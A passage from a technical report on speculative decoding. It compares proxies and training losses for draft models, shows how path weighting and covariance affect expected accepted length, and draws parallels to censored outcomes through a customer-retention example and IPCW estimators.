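| First token | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.65 |
| Second token, after A | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 |
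| Second token, after B | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 |

Taking the smaller probability in each pair, the first-step acceptance rates are

- Draft 1: 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80
- Draft 2: 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85

The two draft models behave identically at the second step. After A, their acceptance rate is 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90. After B, it is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, because they nearly always propose A where the target model nearly always generates B.

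The proxy comes from Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, who use it as a training objective. They run the draft model over text from the target model, work out the acceptance rate at each position, and multiply the rates along the text. In Tian's example, half of the target model's text begins with A and half with B, so the average acceptance rate at the second position is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50. The proxy scores are

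- Draft 1: 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 1.200
- Draft 2: 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.50 = 1.275

The exact expected accepted length uses the chance that each first token is both guessed and accepted:

- Draft 1: 0.80 + (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.80 + 0.480 = 1.280
- Draft 2: 0.85 + (0.35 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10) = 0.85 + 0.365 = 1.215

So the proxy ranks Draft 2 first, and Draft 1 actually gets more tokens accepted. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected counts are:

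| | No token accepted | One | Two | Total tokens accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 200 | 320 | 480 | 1,280 |
| Draft 2 | 150 | 485 | 365 | 1,215 |

Draft 1 fails at the first token more often, but it gets both tokens accepted in 115 more rounds.

The ranking reverses because the distribution of accepted tokens differs from both the target model's and the draft model's. A makes up 62.5% of Draft 1's accepted first tokens, 41% of Draft 2's, and 50% of first tokens in the target model's own text. Both drafts predict the next token well after A and badly after B, so once the first token is accepted, the second is accepted 60% of the time for Draft 1 and 43% for Draft 2. The proxy uses 50% for both.

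Its errors therefore have opposite signs, −0.080 for Draft 1 and +0.060 for Draft 2. They differ by 0.140, more than twice the true gap of 0.065, so this is a misranking by the inequality at the start of the report.

### The gap as a covariance

The proxy and the exact value differ in only one respect, how they weight the first token. To compare them directly, Tian gives each token in the target model's text a path weight:

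$$b_1(v)=\min\!\left(1,\frac{q_1(v)}{p_1(v)}\right).$$

The weight $\min(1,q/p)$ inverts the ratio in the acceptance rule $\min(1,p/q)$, and Tian warns against confusing the two. The rule applies to a token that the draft model has guessed, while the weight applies to a token already in the text. In *Training Parallel Speculative Draft Models by Directly Minimizing Expected Decoding Rounds*, Zhao and Cai (2026) use Bayes' rule to show that the weight is the probability that the token came from an accepted guess rather than a replacement. With Draft 1, B makes up 50% of first tokens, with 30 points from accepted guesses and 20 from replacements, so its weight is 30/50, or 0.6.

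Since $p_1(v)\,b_1(v)=m_1(v)$, averages over the target model's text give both quantities:

$$\text{exact}=a_1+\mathbb{E}_{p}[\,b_1a_2\,],\qquad \text{proxy}=a_1+\mathbb{E}_{p}[b_1]\;\mathbb{E}_{p}[a_2].$$

The second formula uses the fact that the average of $b_1$ is $a_1$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\text{exact}-\text{proxy}=\mathrm{Cov}_{p}(b_1,a_2).$$

The exact value multiplies first and then averages, and the proxy does it the other way round.

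| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Average of $b_1a_2$ | Product of averages | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.480 | 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.400 | +0.080 |
| Draft 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.365 | 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.425 | −0.060 |

The covariance is positive when the tokens that survive are the ones that lead to easy continuations, as with Draft 1. Because the covariance can have either sign, the proxy is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The proxy is exact if all tokens have the same weight, or if the next guess is equally easy after all of them.

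It is also exact for greedy decoding, where the target model always writes its most likely token. Only that token can be accepted, so there is a single branch and no covariance. Xia and colleagues describe their calculation over the target model's text as exact for greedy decoding and approximate for sampling.

The covariance can mislead training as well as selection. In Tian's other example, the target model begins with A 40% of the time and the draft model guesses A 80% of the time. A single number $\theta$ sets how often the draft model guesses A at the second position, whatever the first token was. Accepted first tokens are A twice as often as B, so raising $\theta$, which improves the second guess after A, increases the exact accepted length, $0.86+0.20\,\theta$. In the target model's text, B is the more common first token, and the proxy is $1.02-0.12\,\theta$. Training on the proxy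 would lower $\theta$ when it should raise it. Over the range Tian considers, from 0.1 to 0.9, the proxy is highest where the true accepted length is lowest.

### Reweighting the target model's text

The target model's text is still usable. The proxy is wrong because it counts every continuation in full, even after a token the algorithm would have rejected, and multiplying by the path weights corrects this. For a longer round, let $W_k=b_1b_2\cdots b_k$ be the product of the weights of the first $k$ tokens. Tian shows that the average of $W_k$ over the target model's text is exactly $P(L\ge k)$, so $W_1+\cdots+W_\gamma$ is an unbiased estimate of the expected accepted length.

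A steadier version replaces the last weight in each product with its average, the acceptance rate at that position, which the two models' probabilities already provide. With two guesses, the estimate is $a_1+b_1a_2$:

| | Text begins with A | Text begins with B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 0.80 + 1.0 × 0.90 = 1.70 | 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.86 | 1.280 |
| Draft 2 | 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 1.48 | 0.85 + 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.95 | 1.215 |

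Both averages match the exact values. For Draft 1, the change also cuts the variance of the single-text estimate from 0.40 to 0.18.

Path weights are closely related to the importance weights used earlier. The ordinary importance weight for a token in the target model's text is $q/p$. Multiplying it by the chance of acceptance, $\min(1,p/q)$, gives the path weight, $\min(1,q/p)$. This is the importance weight clipped at 1, but the clipping adds no bias because it reflects what the acceptance rule does. Since no path weight exceeds 1, their products can't either, whereas a single matching rollout in the investing game had a weight of 1,000.

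Overlap is less of a problem too. A draft model may guess tokens that the target model would never write, and these are missing from the log. But the algorithm always rejects them, so leaving them out doesn't affect the estimate of accepted length. The text does need to come from the same distribution $p$ that will check the guesses. Xia and colleagues' training responses, for example, came from greedy decoding. If the target model will later sample, such text lacks the continuations that begin with its less likely tokens, and reweighting can't recover them.

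Because the text doesn't depend on the draft model, one stored collection can be used to evaluate many candidates. *Super Apriel* (2026) uses stored text from the target model this way to estimate acceptance for many possible draft models. Zhao and Cai add that comparing candidates on the same texts removes the variation that comes from giving each one different texts. In the two-draft example, the steadier estimate needs about 23 shared texts for the true gap of 0.065 to equal two standard errors, compared with about 230 per draft if each has separate texts.

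Each draft model can instead make its own guesses, as in *Directly Maximizing On-Policy Expected Accepted Length for Speculative Decoding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This method adds up the survival chances along the guessed text. It needs no path weights, because the draft model's own guesses already have the right frequencies. Multiplying the chance of making a guess by its chance of survival gives $\min(p,q)$ again, so both methods give the same number on average. However, the target model has to evaluate a new set of guesses for each candidate.

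### From one round to a whole text

Expected accepted length is a proxy for speed, and in this example it doesn't determine which draft model finishes a text sooner. In *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024) count the rejections over a complete text, assuming that the draft model takes no time to run and can guess to the end of the text. They prove that the expected number of rejections is the sum of the rejection rates at each position, averaged over the target model's text without reweighting.

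For a text of two tokens, this gives

- Draft 1: 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 rejections
- Draft 2: 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.65 rejections

Each rejection requires another run of the target model, so Draft 2 is slightly faster. The difference comes from what happens after a rejection. When the algorithm rejects Draft 1's first guess, it always substitutes B, and the next guess, after B, is rejected 90% of the time. When it rejects Draft 2's first guess, it always substitutes A, and the next guess is usually accepted. The accepted length of the first round doesn't count these later guesses. Over the whole text, the draft model eventually has to guess at every position, and the replacements ensure that the text at each position follows the target model's distribution, so the unweighted average is correct for this purpose.

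Tian's reversal therefore holds for one round from a fixed starting point. In that setting, text from another policy is usable if each continuation is weighted by the probability that it would have survived. A different objective may require different weights, or no correct weights may exist.

Yin and colleagues' formula also requires each prediction to depend only on the text before it. Some newer draft models predict a whole block of tokens at once, and their prediction for a given position also depends on where the round began. Xia and colleagues partly account for this kind of dependence between rounds in a second version of their objective, which weights each position by the chance that a round starts there.

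Zhao and Cai calculate the expected number of rounds for each stored text exactly. They go through the text position by position, using the path weights to calculate the probability, or occupancy, of each combination of round start and current position. Adding up the occupancies of the positions where a new round begins gives the expected number of rounds. They also prove that choosing the longest accepted length in every round can be suboptimal, because it affects where the next round starts. For blocks of seven guesses, they construct a target model for which another draft model of the same type produces over 3% more tokens per round across the whole text than this strategy does.

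## Draft models in use: what the proxies predicted

Tian chose the probabilities in the two-token example to make the ranking reverse. The ranking might not reverse for trained draft models, for instance if the covariance were about the same for all of them. Tian therefore also trained draft models with different objectives and compared a proxy logged during training with the text accepted in use. The ranking reversed there too, though by a small margin.

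### The proxy logged during training

The target model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. Every draft model had the same architecture, called Domino, and proposed seven tokens per round. Tian trained them all on the same text, which the target model had written at temperature 1. (Temperature controls the randomness of sampling, and lower values favour the likeliest tokens.) Only the loss differed, meaning the quantity that training tries to reduce:

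- Cross-entropy, the usual choice, penalises the draft model for giving a low probability to the token that the target model wrote.
- Static LK rewards the acceptance rate at each position separately.
- WTV, short for windowed total variation, rewards the product of acceptance rates that Xia and colleagues proposed.
- REAL rewards Tian's path-weighted estimate of accepted length.

Static LK, WTV and REAL also include 10% cross-entropy, which Tian added to stabilise training. The comparison included two more losses aimed at accepted length, VSD and DBLast, with the same 10% cross-entropy added.

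The proxy uses only the draft model's most likely token at each position. Let $c_i$ be the share of cases in which that token agrees with the target model at position $i$ of a round. The score combines these shares in the way that WTV combines acceptance rates:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{7}\;\prod_{i=1}^{k} c_i .$$

The WTV draft model scored higher than the REAL one throughout training, and a model trained on cross-entropy alone also beat REAL. Tian then ran the finished models on nine sets of tasks, including coding, mathematics, translation and summarisation, with five random seeds. The counts of tokens per round below include the token supplied by the target model.

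| Loss | First token accepted | All seven accepted | Tokens per round | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | – | – | 4.668 | – |
| VSD | 84.7% | 28.6% | 4.657 | 4,536 |
| WTV | 84.4% | 30.4% | 4.715 | 4,553 |
| Static LK | 84.7% | 30.6% | 4.740 | 4,622 |
| DBLast | 84.4% | 30.4% | 4.749 | 4,649 |
| REAL | 84.7% | 31.5% | 4.792 | 4,662 |

REAL produced 1.6% more tokens per round than WTV and 2.7% more than cross-entropy, so the proxy ranked both pairs in the wrong order. The table also contains a mild case of the reversal in the two-token example. VSD had slightly more first tokens accepted than DBLast, but it lost more rounds at later positions and produced less text.

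### Why the proxy was wrong

The logged score differs from expected accepted length in two ways. It multiplies averages, so it misses the covariance between which tokens are accepted and how easy their continuations are. It also replaces the overlap between two distributions with a check of whether their top choices match.

*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026) gives an example of how much this second simplification can matter. Suppose the target model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the draft model gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Their top choices never agree, yet the acceptance rate is 0.98. If the draft model instead gives A a probability of 0.99, its top choice always agrees with the target model's, but the acceptance rate is only 0.52.

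In Tian's training logs, the covariance stayed positive for both REAL and WTV, so the WTV formula underestimated the accepted length of both draft models. The covariance was larger for REAL, which suggests a larger underestimate, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of comparing top choices. The path-weighted estimate ranked the two models correctly on validation data, with 4.380 for REAL and 4.357 for WTV.

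Meng's own measurements used different models, a 7-billion-parameter target and a 1.5-billion-parameter draft, on mathematics problems. When Meng raised the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 on 100 of the problems, the share of proposals matching the target model's top choice fell from 91.7% to 83.6%, while the true acceptance rate fell only from 92.7% to 91.5%. An engineer who tracked only the share of matches would think the draft model had become much worse.

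Training produced a similar mismatch in the other direction. Meng trained the draft model to imitate about 10,000 correct solutions. Agreement on words such as "wait" and "however", where the draft model fails most often, rose from 64.5% to 70.9%, but tokens per round under sampling went from 4.990 to 4.961, so the better agreement brought no extra accepted text. Meng used one family of target models and one seed, and didn't compare REAL with WTV, so the experiment supports Tian's explanation but doesn't replicate Tian's result.

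### How stable the order is

REAL beat WTV on all five seeds, and no model's average varied by more than 0.021 tokens between seeds. But the seeds changed only the sampling during evaluation. The main experiment reports one trained draft model per loss, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if Tian repeated the training.

Tian's earlier pilot suggests this could matter. There, Qwen3-0.6B drafted for the larger Qwen3-8B, and WTV had an accepted length of 3.94, compared with 3.53 for the path-weighted objective. Without an auxiliary loss, the path-weighted objective trained successfully in only one of four runs. A noisier version, which used sampled path weights throughout, collapsed in all four. Tian considers the comparison with WTV inconclusive because the evaluation had only 64 prompts and a large variance. Still, an estimate that is right on average can be a poor training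 objective if it is too noisy, and a biased one may then produce a better draft model.

The order also depends on how the system samples. Tian trained all the models on text sampled at temperature 1, then tested them at lower temperatures and with greedy proposals, where the draft model always proposes its most likely token but the target model still samples.

| Tokens per round | WTV | Static LK | REAL |
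|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 4.715 | 4.740 | 4.792 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.867 | 4.925 | 4.935 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4.981 | 5.002 | 4.993 |
| Temperature 1, greedy proposals | 4.530 | 4.544 | 4.537 |

At low temperatures the target model nearly always continues in the same way, so there are fewer branches for the path weights to correct. Static LK comes first in two settings, leading REAL by less than 0.01 tokens in each.

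Different studies also rank the losses differently. Xia and colleagues tested WTV on the same two models as Tian's pilot and found a clear advantage at temperature 1, with an accepted length of 3.169 against 2.829 for a version of the LK loss. In Tian's main experiment, static LK was slightly ahead of WTV. Xia and colleagues used an ordinary small language model as the draft and trained WTV without cross-entropy, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. WTV's advantage disappeared when the target model decoded greedily. In one greedy test, where the draft model proposed a tree of alternative continuations, WTV came last among all the losses.

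The two papers also report different results from training on greedily decoded text. Xia and colleagues got their gains from text the target model had decoded greedily. In Tian's pilot, WTV trained on greedy text had an accepted length of 2.50, slightly below the untrained draft model's 2.58, while training on sampled text raised it to 3.94. In theory, sampled text should work better here, but the prompts and the amount of training also differed.

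### Training on the draft model's own proposals

The draft models discussed so far learned from text that the target model wrote. *Draft-OPD* (2026) instead trains a draft model on its own proposals. It runs speculative decoding, so the target model still corrects the text, and it records where each round of proposals begins. It then replays the proposals from those points, including the rejected ones. For accepted tokens, the loss mainly penalises the draft model for giving too little probability to tokens the target model would write, while for rejected tokens it mainly penalises giving too much probability to tokens the target model wouldn't write.

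FReDraft (Zhang et al., November 2026) also trains on the draft model's own proposals, but it maximizes their expected accepted length. This objective weights each guess by the chance that checking reaches it, and also gives it credit for the later guesses that its acceptance makes possible.

The main comparison used a draft architecture called DFlash, which makes 15 guesses at once. All the methods started from draft models trained on the target model's text and continued training with the same 16,000 prompts. The figures below are averages over seven benchmarks with Qwen3-4B as the target model, and speed-up is relative to running the target model alone.

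| Method | Source of text in further training | Speed-up, temperature 0 | Speed-up, temperature 1 | Accepted length, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Target model | 3.13 | 2.72 | 5.34 |
| D-PACE | Target model | 3.20 | 2.75 | 5.42 |
| LK loss | Target model | 3.34 | 2.85 | 5.58 |
| Draft-OPD | Draft model's proposals | 3.45 | 2.97 | 5.70 |
| FReDraft | Draft model's proposals | 3.79 | 3.27 | 6.01 |

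D-PACE is a form of cross-entropy that weights some positions more than others. The five methods ranked in the same order whether the target was Qwen3-8B or a Llama model.

At temperature 1, FReDraft was 15% faster than the LK loss, but the two differ in both training text and loss. Draft-OPD is a more useful comparison because, like FReDraft, it learns from the draft model's proposals. Draft-OPD was 4% faster than the LK loss, and FReDraft was 10% faster than Draft-OPD. That 10% gain must come from how FReDraft uses the proposals, since both methods collect them in the same way.

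Zhang and colleagues then changed parts of FReDraft, keeping the draft model's own proposals as training data:

- One variant estimated the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, from the sampled tokens alone. It did worse than ordinary cross-entropy training on the target model's text. About 88% of the sampled tokens contributed nothing to the gradient.
- Another variant replaced the survival-based weights with fixed weights that shrink at each position. It did slightly worse than Draft-OPD, which uses similar fixed weights.
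- A third kept the survival-based weights but used Draft-OPD's penalties for accepted and rejected tokens. It beat Draft-OPD, though not the full method.

A draft model's own proposals are therefore not enough to make training work well. The weights and a low-noise gradient estimate also matter. Most of the improvement over the failed variant came from using the target model's probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, instead of only the token the draft model sampled.

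We can't tell from these variants whether the draft model has to train on its own proposals, because none of them applies FReDraft's objective to the target model's text. REAL does something close to this, since its path weights give the same expected accepted length from that text, and it still beat the other losses at temperature 1. So training on the draft model's own proposals isn't the only remedy. Neither paper compares REAL with FReDraft on the same models, so we don't know whether training on those proposals helps further in practice.

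FReDraft's advantage probably has little to do with the covariance, because its lead over Draft-OPD was still 10% at temperature 0, where there is no covariance. WTV, the loss that omits the covariance, wasn't among the methods tested.

The position of the gains is a more likely explanation. FReDraft's acceptance rate was clearly higher than its rivals' at positions 3 to 8. Some rivals did better towards the end of the 15 guesses, but checking seldom gets that far. Suppose it reaches position 12 in one round out of ten. Raising the acceptance rate there by 10 percentage points then adds 0.01 accepted tokens per round at that position, while the same improvement at position 1 adds 0.1. An unweighted average over all positions gives both improvements equal weight.

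### From accepted length to speed

People use draft models to save time, so accepted length is a proxy for speed. In Tian's experiment, the losses ranked in the same order by accepted length as by throughput, the number of tokens produced per second. REAL's throughput was 2.4% higher than WTV's. The sizes of the gaps matched less well. WTV produced 1.2% more tokens per round than VSD but only 0.4% more per second, and REAL's lead over DBLast was 0.9% per round but only 0.3% per second.

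Zhang and colleagues tested how well several proxies predicted which queries would speed up most with one draft model, trained with FReDraft. A rank correlation of 1 means that a proxy puts the queries in exactly the right order.

| Proxy | Rank correlation with speed-up |
|---|---|
| Average acceptance rate over all positions | 0.69 |
| Expected reachable length | 0.81 |
| Expected accepted length | 0.96 |
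| Actual accepted length | 0.98 |

Expected reachable length is the average number of tokens for which the draft model's samples would match a text written by the target model before the first mismatch. It underlies D-PACE, but it has a serious flaw, because it can rank a worse draft model above a better one. Suppose the target model chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 at each of two positions. A draft model with identical probabilities matches the first token with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so its reachable length is 0.52 + 0.52² = 0.79. An overconfident draft model that chooses A with probability 0.9 has a higher reachable length of 0.92. But its acceptance rate is 0.7 and its accepted length is 1.19, while the identical draft model never has a guess rejected and has an accepted length of 2.

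D-PACE smooths its weights, and it still has some use for training despite the flaw. Tian measured 4.760 tokens per round for it, more than for static LK or WTV. When Tian used D-PACE's weights in the cross-entropy part of REAL, the result rose slightly, from 4.792 to 4.796.

The correlation of 0.98 was measured across queries answered with the same draft model, which takes about as long to make its guesses each time. Accepted length is less reliable for comparing draft models with different designs. EAGLE-3, for example, makes its guesses one after another, whereas DFlash makes them all at once. With Qwen3-8B at temperature 1, EAGLE-3 had a higher accepted length than DFlash trained with cross-entropy (4.72 against 4.53) but about half the speed-up (1.69 against 3.33), so choosing by accepted length would mean choosing the slower model.

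Even for a single draft-model design, the benefit depends on the software that runs the models. Zhang and colleagues also tested the DFlash draft models in SGLang, an open-source system for serving language models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, with Qwen3-4B as the target, FReDraft increased accepted length by 31% over cross-entropy training. It increased throughput by 11% with one request at a time and by 10% with 32 at once. FReDraft still ranked higher, but its gain in throughput was about a third of its gain in accepted length.

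## Outcomes cut off before they finish: capped drafts and customer retention

In the comparisons above, each draft model proposed a capped number of tokens per round, such as 7 or 15. A log made with short drafts doesn't show how longer ones would have done, because when every token in a draft is accepted, the log shows only that the accepted length was at least the cap. This is called censoring, and it also happens to customer records when a company stops tracking customers who haven't left yet.

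### Judging six-token drafts from two-token drafts

Suppose a system always drafts two tokens per round, and an engineer wants to know whether drafting six would be faster. Each drafted token has a 0.9 chance of acceptance if all the drafted tokens before it were accepted. Running the target model takes 1 unit of time, drafting a token takes 0.1, and each round also adds one token from the target model.

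With two-token drafts, a round yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 tokens for 1.2 units, or 2.26 tokens per unit. The log contains no accepted third token, so the engineer counts tokens three to six as rejected. Six-token drafts then appear to yield the same 2.71 tokens for 1.6 units, or 1.69 per unit, and rank below two-token drafts. They would actually yield 5.22 tokens, or 3.26 per unit, which makes them 44% faster.

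But the engineer's ranking could also have been right. If acceptance fell to 0.2 from the third token onward, long drafts would yield only 1.82 tokens per unit. The log would look the same in either case:

| Acceptance from the third token on | Rounds in the log with 0, 1 and 2 tokens accepted | Short drafts, tokens per unit | Long drafts, tokens per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10%, 9%, 81% | 2.26 | 3.26 |
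| 0.55 | 10%, 9%, 81% | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| 0.2 | 10%, 9%, 81% | 2.26 | 1.82 |

Reweighting can't show which draft length is better, because it only changes how much each recorded round counts, and no recorded round has a third token. From the log, we can only conclude that long drafts yield between 1.69 tokens per unit, if every later token fails, and 3.72, if every later token succeeds. Short drafts yield 2.26, which is within that range, so either length could be better.

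The engineer could find out by drafting six tokens in a random 5% of rounds. If acceptance does fall to 0.2, this slows the system by about 1.3%. After 1,000 rounds, the 50 six-token rounds would average about 5.2 tokens in the first case and 2.9 in the last. The two draft lengths are equally fast when that average is 3.6, and both 5.2 and 2.9 are about five standard errors from 3.6.

Real draft models may resemble either case. *PACER* (2026), on a method that drafts in blocks, reports a sharp decline in acceptance at later positions. Meng found no such decline over long texts when the draft model was an independent small language model. Earlier work had reported a decline in purpose-trained draft models and attributed it to their drafting for longer than they had in training. Some measures also fall at later positions even when the acceptance rate is constant. At a constant rate of 0.9,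 the sixth token survives in only 53% of rounds, because the five before it must survive too.

### Customers who haven't left yet

A subscription company is comparing two offers. Offer A keeps every customer for 10 months. Offer B keeps half its customers for 4 months and the other half for 24, an average of 14. The company follows a random 80% of customers for 12 months and the rest for 36.

Everyone on offer A leaves during follow-up, so A scores 10 by any of the methods below. Of 100 customers on offer B, 50 leave after 4 months, 40 are still subscribed when follow-up ends at 12 months, and 10 leave after 24 months.

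| Method | Calculation for offer B | Score for B (true value 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the recorded durations | (50 × 4 + 40 × 12 + 10 × 24)/100 | 9.2 |
| Drop the unfinished cases | (50 × 4 + 10 × 24)/60 | 7.3 |
| Weight the finished cases | (50 × 1 × 4 + 10 × 5 × 24)/100 | 14.0 |

Averaging the recorded durations treats 40 current customers as if they had left at 12 months. Dropping them is worse, because it removes most of the customers who stay longest. Both methods rank B below A.

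The last row uses inverse probability of censoring weighting, or IPCW. It also drops the unfinished cases, but weights each finished case by one divided by the chance that follow-up would last that long. Everyone is followed for at least 4 months, so a customer who leaves at 4 months gets a weight of 1. Only 20% are followed for 24 months, so a customer who leaves at 24 months gets a weight of 5, which makes up for four similar customers whose follow-up ended early. As in importance weighting, the probability of appearing in the log cancels.

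The correct average again depends on a few heavily weighted cases. In a log with 20 customers on offer B, there is a 39% chance that fewer than two have a recorded departure at 24 months, in which case B ranks below A. Self-normalising the weights reduces the chance of misranking to about 21%.

Another version also uses the unfinished cases. For each month, it divides the share of customers known to be still subscribed by the chance of being followed that far. For offer B this gives 100% up to month 4, 50% from then to month 12, and 10%/0.2 = 50% from then to month 24. Summing these shares over the months gives 4 + 4 + 6 = 14 months. All 20 customers now contribute to the first 12 months, and the chance of misranking falls to about 17%.

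### When nobody is followed long enough

Now suppose the company follows everyone for only 12 months. On offer B, 50 customers leave after 4 months and 50 are still subscribed at the end. The company records no departures at 24 months, so no customer gets the weight of 5. Weighting only the customers who left gives B a score of 2, or 4 with self-normalised weights.

The remaining customers might leave at 13 months, which would make the average 8.5 months, or at 24 months, which would make it 14. B is better than A if they stay for more than 16 months on average, but the log has no evidence of whether they do. Their departures are missing in the same way the third token was.

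The company can still compare average durations counted only up to 12 months, which statisticians call restricted means. These are 10 months for A and 8 for B. The comparison is valid, but it ranks A above B, the reverse of the order for full durations. B overtakes A only when the limit passes 16 months, much as the investing policy overtook the harvesting policy after six steps. Leete, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning for Right Censored Data*, cut every duration at the longest follow-up time in the study. This makes the target measurable, but it replaces censoring with truncation.

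### Combining the two kinds of weight

Now suppose the company gave offer A to a random 90% of customers and offer B to the other 10%, and wants to know what would happen if everyone got B. Each customer on B gets an importance weight of 10. A customer who leaves B after 24 months also gets the censoring weight of 5, for a combined weight of 10 × 5 = 50. In a log of 1,000 customers, about ten have this weight, and they account for 12 of the 14 months in B's score.

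To write this generally, let $D$ be the true duration and $C$ the time at which follow-up ends. The log contains $Y=\min(D,C)$ and a marker $\delta$, which is 1 if the case finished. With $w$ for the importance weight, $s$ for what is known about the customer, $a$ for the offer, and $G(t\mid s,a)$ for the chance that follow-up lasts to time $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\frac{\delta_i\,Y_i}{\hat G(Y_i\mid s_i,a_i)}.$$

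Leete and colleagues warn that dividing by two probabilities compounds the variance. They avoid the censoring weights by replacing each unfinished duration with a prediction of its full length, based on the customer, the treatment and how long the customer has already stayed. But in the example, the prediction for a customer still subscribed at 12 months would come from the same ten people who left at 24 months.

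Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, use the month-by-month version. For any time $t$, they estimate the probability that a customer would still be there under the target policy:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPCW-IPS}}(\pi,t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\frac{\mathbf 1\{Y_i>t\}}{\hat G(t\mid s_i,a_i)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{Y_i>t\}$ is 1 if the log shows the customer still there after time $t$, and 0 otherwise. (IPS is another name for importance weighting.) The doubly robust form adds a fitted survival model $\hat S$:

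$$\hat V_{\text{IPCW-DR}}(\pi,t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat S(t\mid s_i,\pi)+w_i\left(\frac{\mathbf 1\{Y_i>t\}}{\hat G(t\mid s_i,a_i)}-\hat S(t\mid s_i,a_i)\right)\right].$$

Here $\hat S(t\mid s,\pi)$ is the model's prediction averaged over the target policy's actions. Integrating either estimate from 0 to a limit $\tau$ gives the restricted mean duration. Kubota and colleagues stress that $\tau$ is part of the objective and not a setting to tune.

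Their proofs assume that overlap holds and that $D$ and $C$ are independent among customers with the same recorded features and action. Dividing by $G$ also requires $G$ to be above zero up to $\tau$. This condition failed when nobody was followed past 12 months.

IPCW-DR is doubly robust only if the censoring model is right. In that case, its estimate is correct on average if either the behaviour policy's probabilities or the survival model is also right. For example, at month 20 of offer B, half the customers remain and follow-up reaches 20% of customers. If the analyst assumes it reaches 40%, the retention estimate averages 25% instead of 50%, even when the survival model and the importance weights are perfect.

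### Which censoring errors change the order

Kubota and colleagues also derive the error from ignoring censoring. At time $t$, the standard estimates are wrong on average by

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[S(t\mid s,a)\,\big(G(t\mid s,a)-1\big)\big],$$

which is never positive. In other words, each true survival probability $S$ gets multiplied by $G$.

If $G$ is the same for every customer and action, this multiplies all the policies' scores by the same number and leaves their order correct. At month 20, for example, the uncorrected figures are 0% for A and 10% for B, and B is better. The misranking comes from adding up the months. Follow-up past month 12 is only 20%, so B's later lead counts at only a fifth of its true size, while A's lead between months 4 and 10 counts in full. Even at a single date, the order can change if follow-up differs between actions or kinds of customer.

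The simulations used to test the estimators had ten actions, 500 to 10,000 records, and censoring in 10% to 50% of cases. Adding records made the IPCW methods steadily more accurate but didn't reduce the bias of the standard methods.

They also built a semi-synthetic test from the logs of a Starbucks rewards programme. The outcome was the time from receiving one of ten offers to the first purchase, capped at 120 hours, with shorter times being better. They generated the "true" times from a model fitted to part of the data, then added censoring that depended on age and income. They deliberately gave the estimators simpler models that left out the details of each offer. In a related experiment, they used each method to learn a policy under a budget.

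| Method | Typical error in a policy's value (hours) | Average time to purchase under the learned policy (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted outcome model | 5.5 | 48.9 |
| Importance weighting | 14.7 | 39.6 |
| Doubly robust | 13.8 | 39.1 |
| IPCW-IPS | 3.4 | 39.4 |
| IPCW-DR | 3.3 | 38.2 |

The typical errors are the square roots of the reported mean squared errors. Correcting for censoring cut the error of importance weighting by more than three quarters but improved the learned policy by only 0.2 hours, well within the variation between trials. The standard methods greatly underestimated the time to purchase, but apparently by similar amounts for the policies that mattered, so they still ranked those policies mostly correctly. IPCW-DR showed a clearer gain, of about one hour over the uncorrected doubly robust method.

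The fitted outcome model, by contrast, estimated a given policy's value much more accurately than uncorrected importance weighting did, but it led to the worst policy by over nine hours. This is probably because a learner using such a model picks whichever offer the model overrates. The two experiments differed somewhat, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a method's accuracy on one policy is a poor guide to how well it will choose among many.

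### When the behaviour policy affects follow-up

The company might follow customers on offer B for longer because the offer is new, or follow high spenders for longer on either offer. IPCW can handle this if the log records the offer and the spending, because $G$ can depend on both. The analyst needs to estimate $G$ separately for each group.

This weighting can't handle follow-up that depends on something missing from the log. Suppose that, among the longer-staying half of B's customers, half leave after 14 months and half after 34. B's average stay is still 14 months. At 12 months, staff keep following one in five of the remaining customers, but they choose people who have complained, all of whom leave at 14 months. The analyst sees 20% follow-up and applies a weight of 5 as before. B now scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 × 14 = 9, below A. The log looks exactly as it would if every customer who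 passed 12 months left at 14, so more records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Something similar could happen in the HIV clinic records to which Leete and colleagues apply their method, where the outcome is how long a patient stays on a drug regimen. If patients who are about to switch drugs stop coming to the clinic for reasons the chart doesn't record, their regimens will look more durable than they are. The Starbucks test doesn't cover this problem because its added censoring depended only on features that the censoring model could use.

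With draft models, the behaviour policy sets when recording ends, because draft length is one of its actions. If the length is chosen at random with known probabilities, the censoring weight is an importance weight. For example, if 5% of rounds use six-token drafts, each of those rounds gets a weight of 20. But if the system always stops when the draft model has low confidence, the logs contain no data on what would have happened had it continued at those points.

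### How draft-length systems learn what lies past the cap

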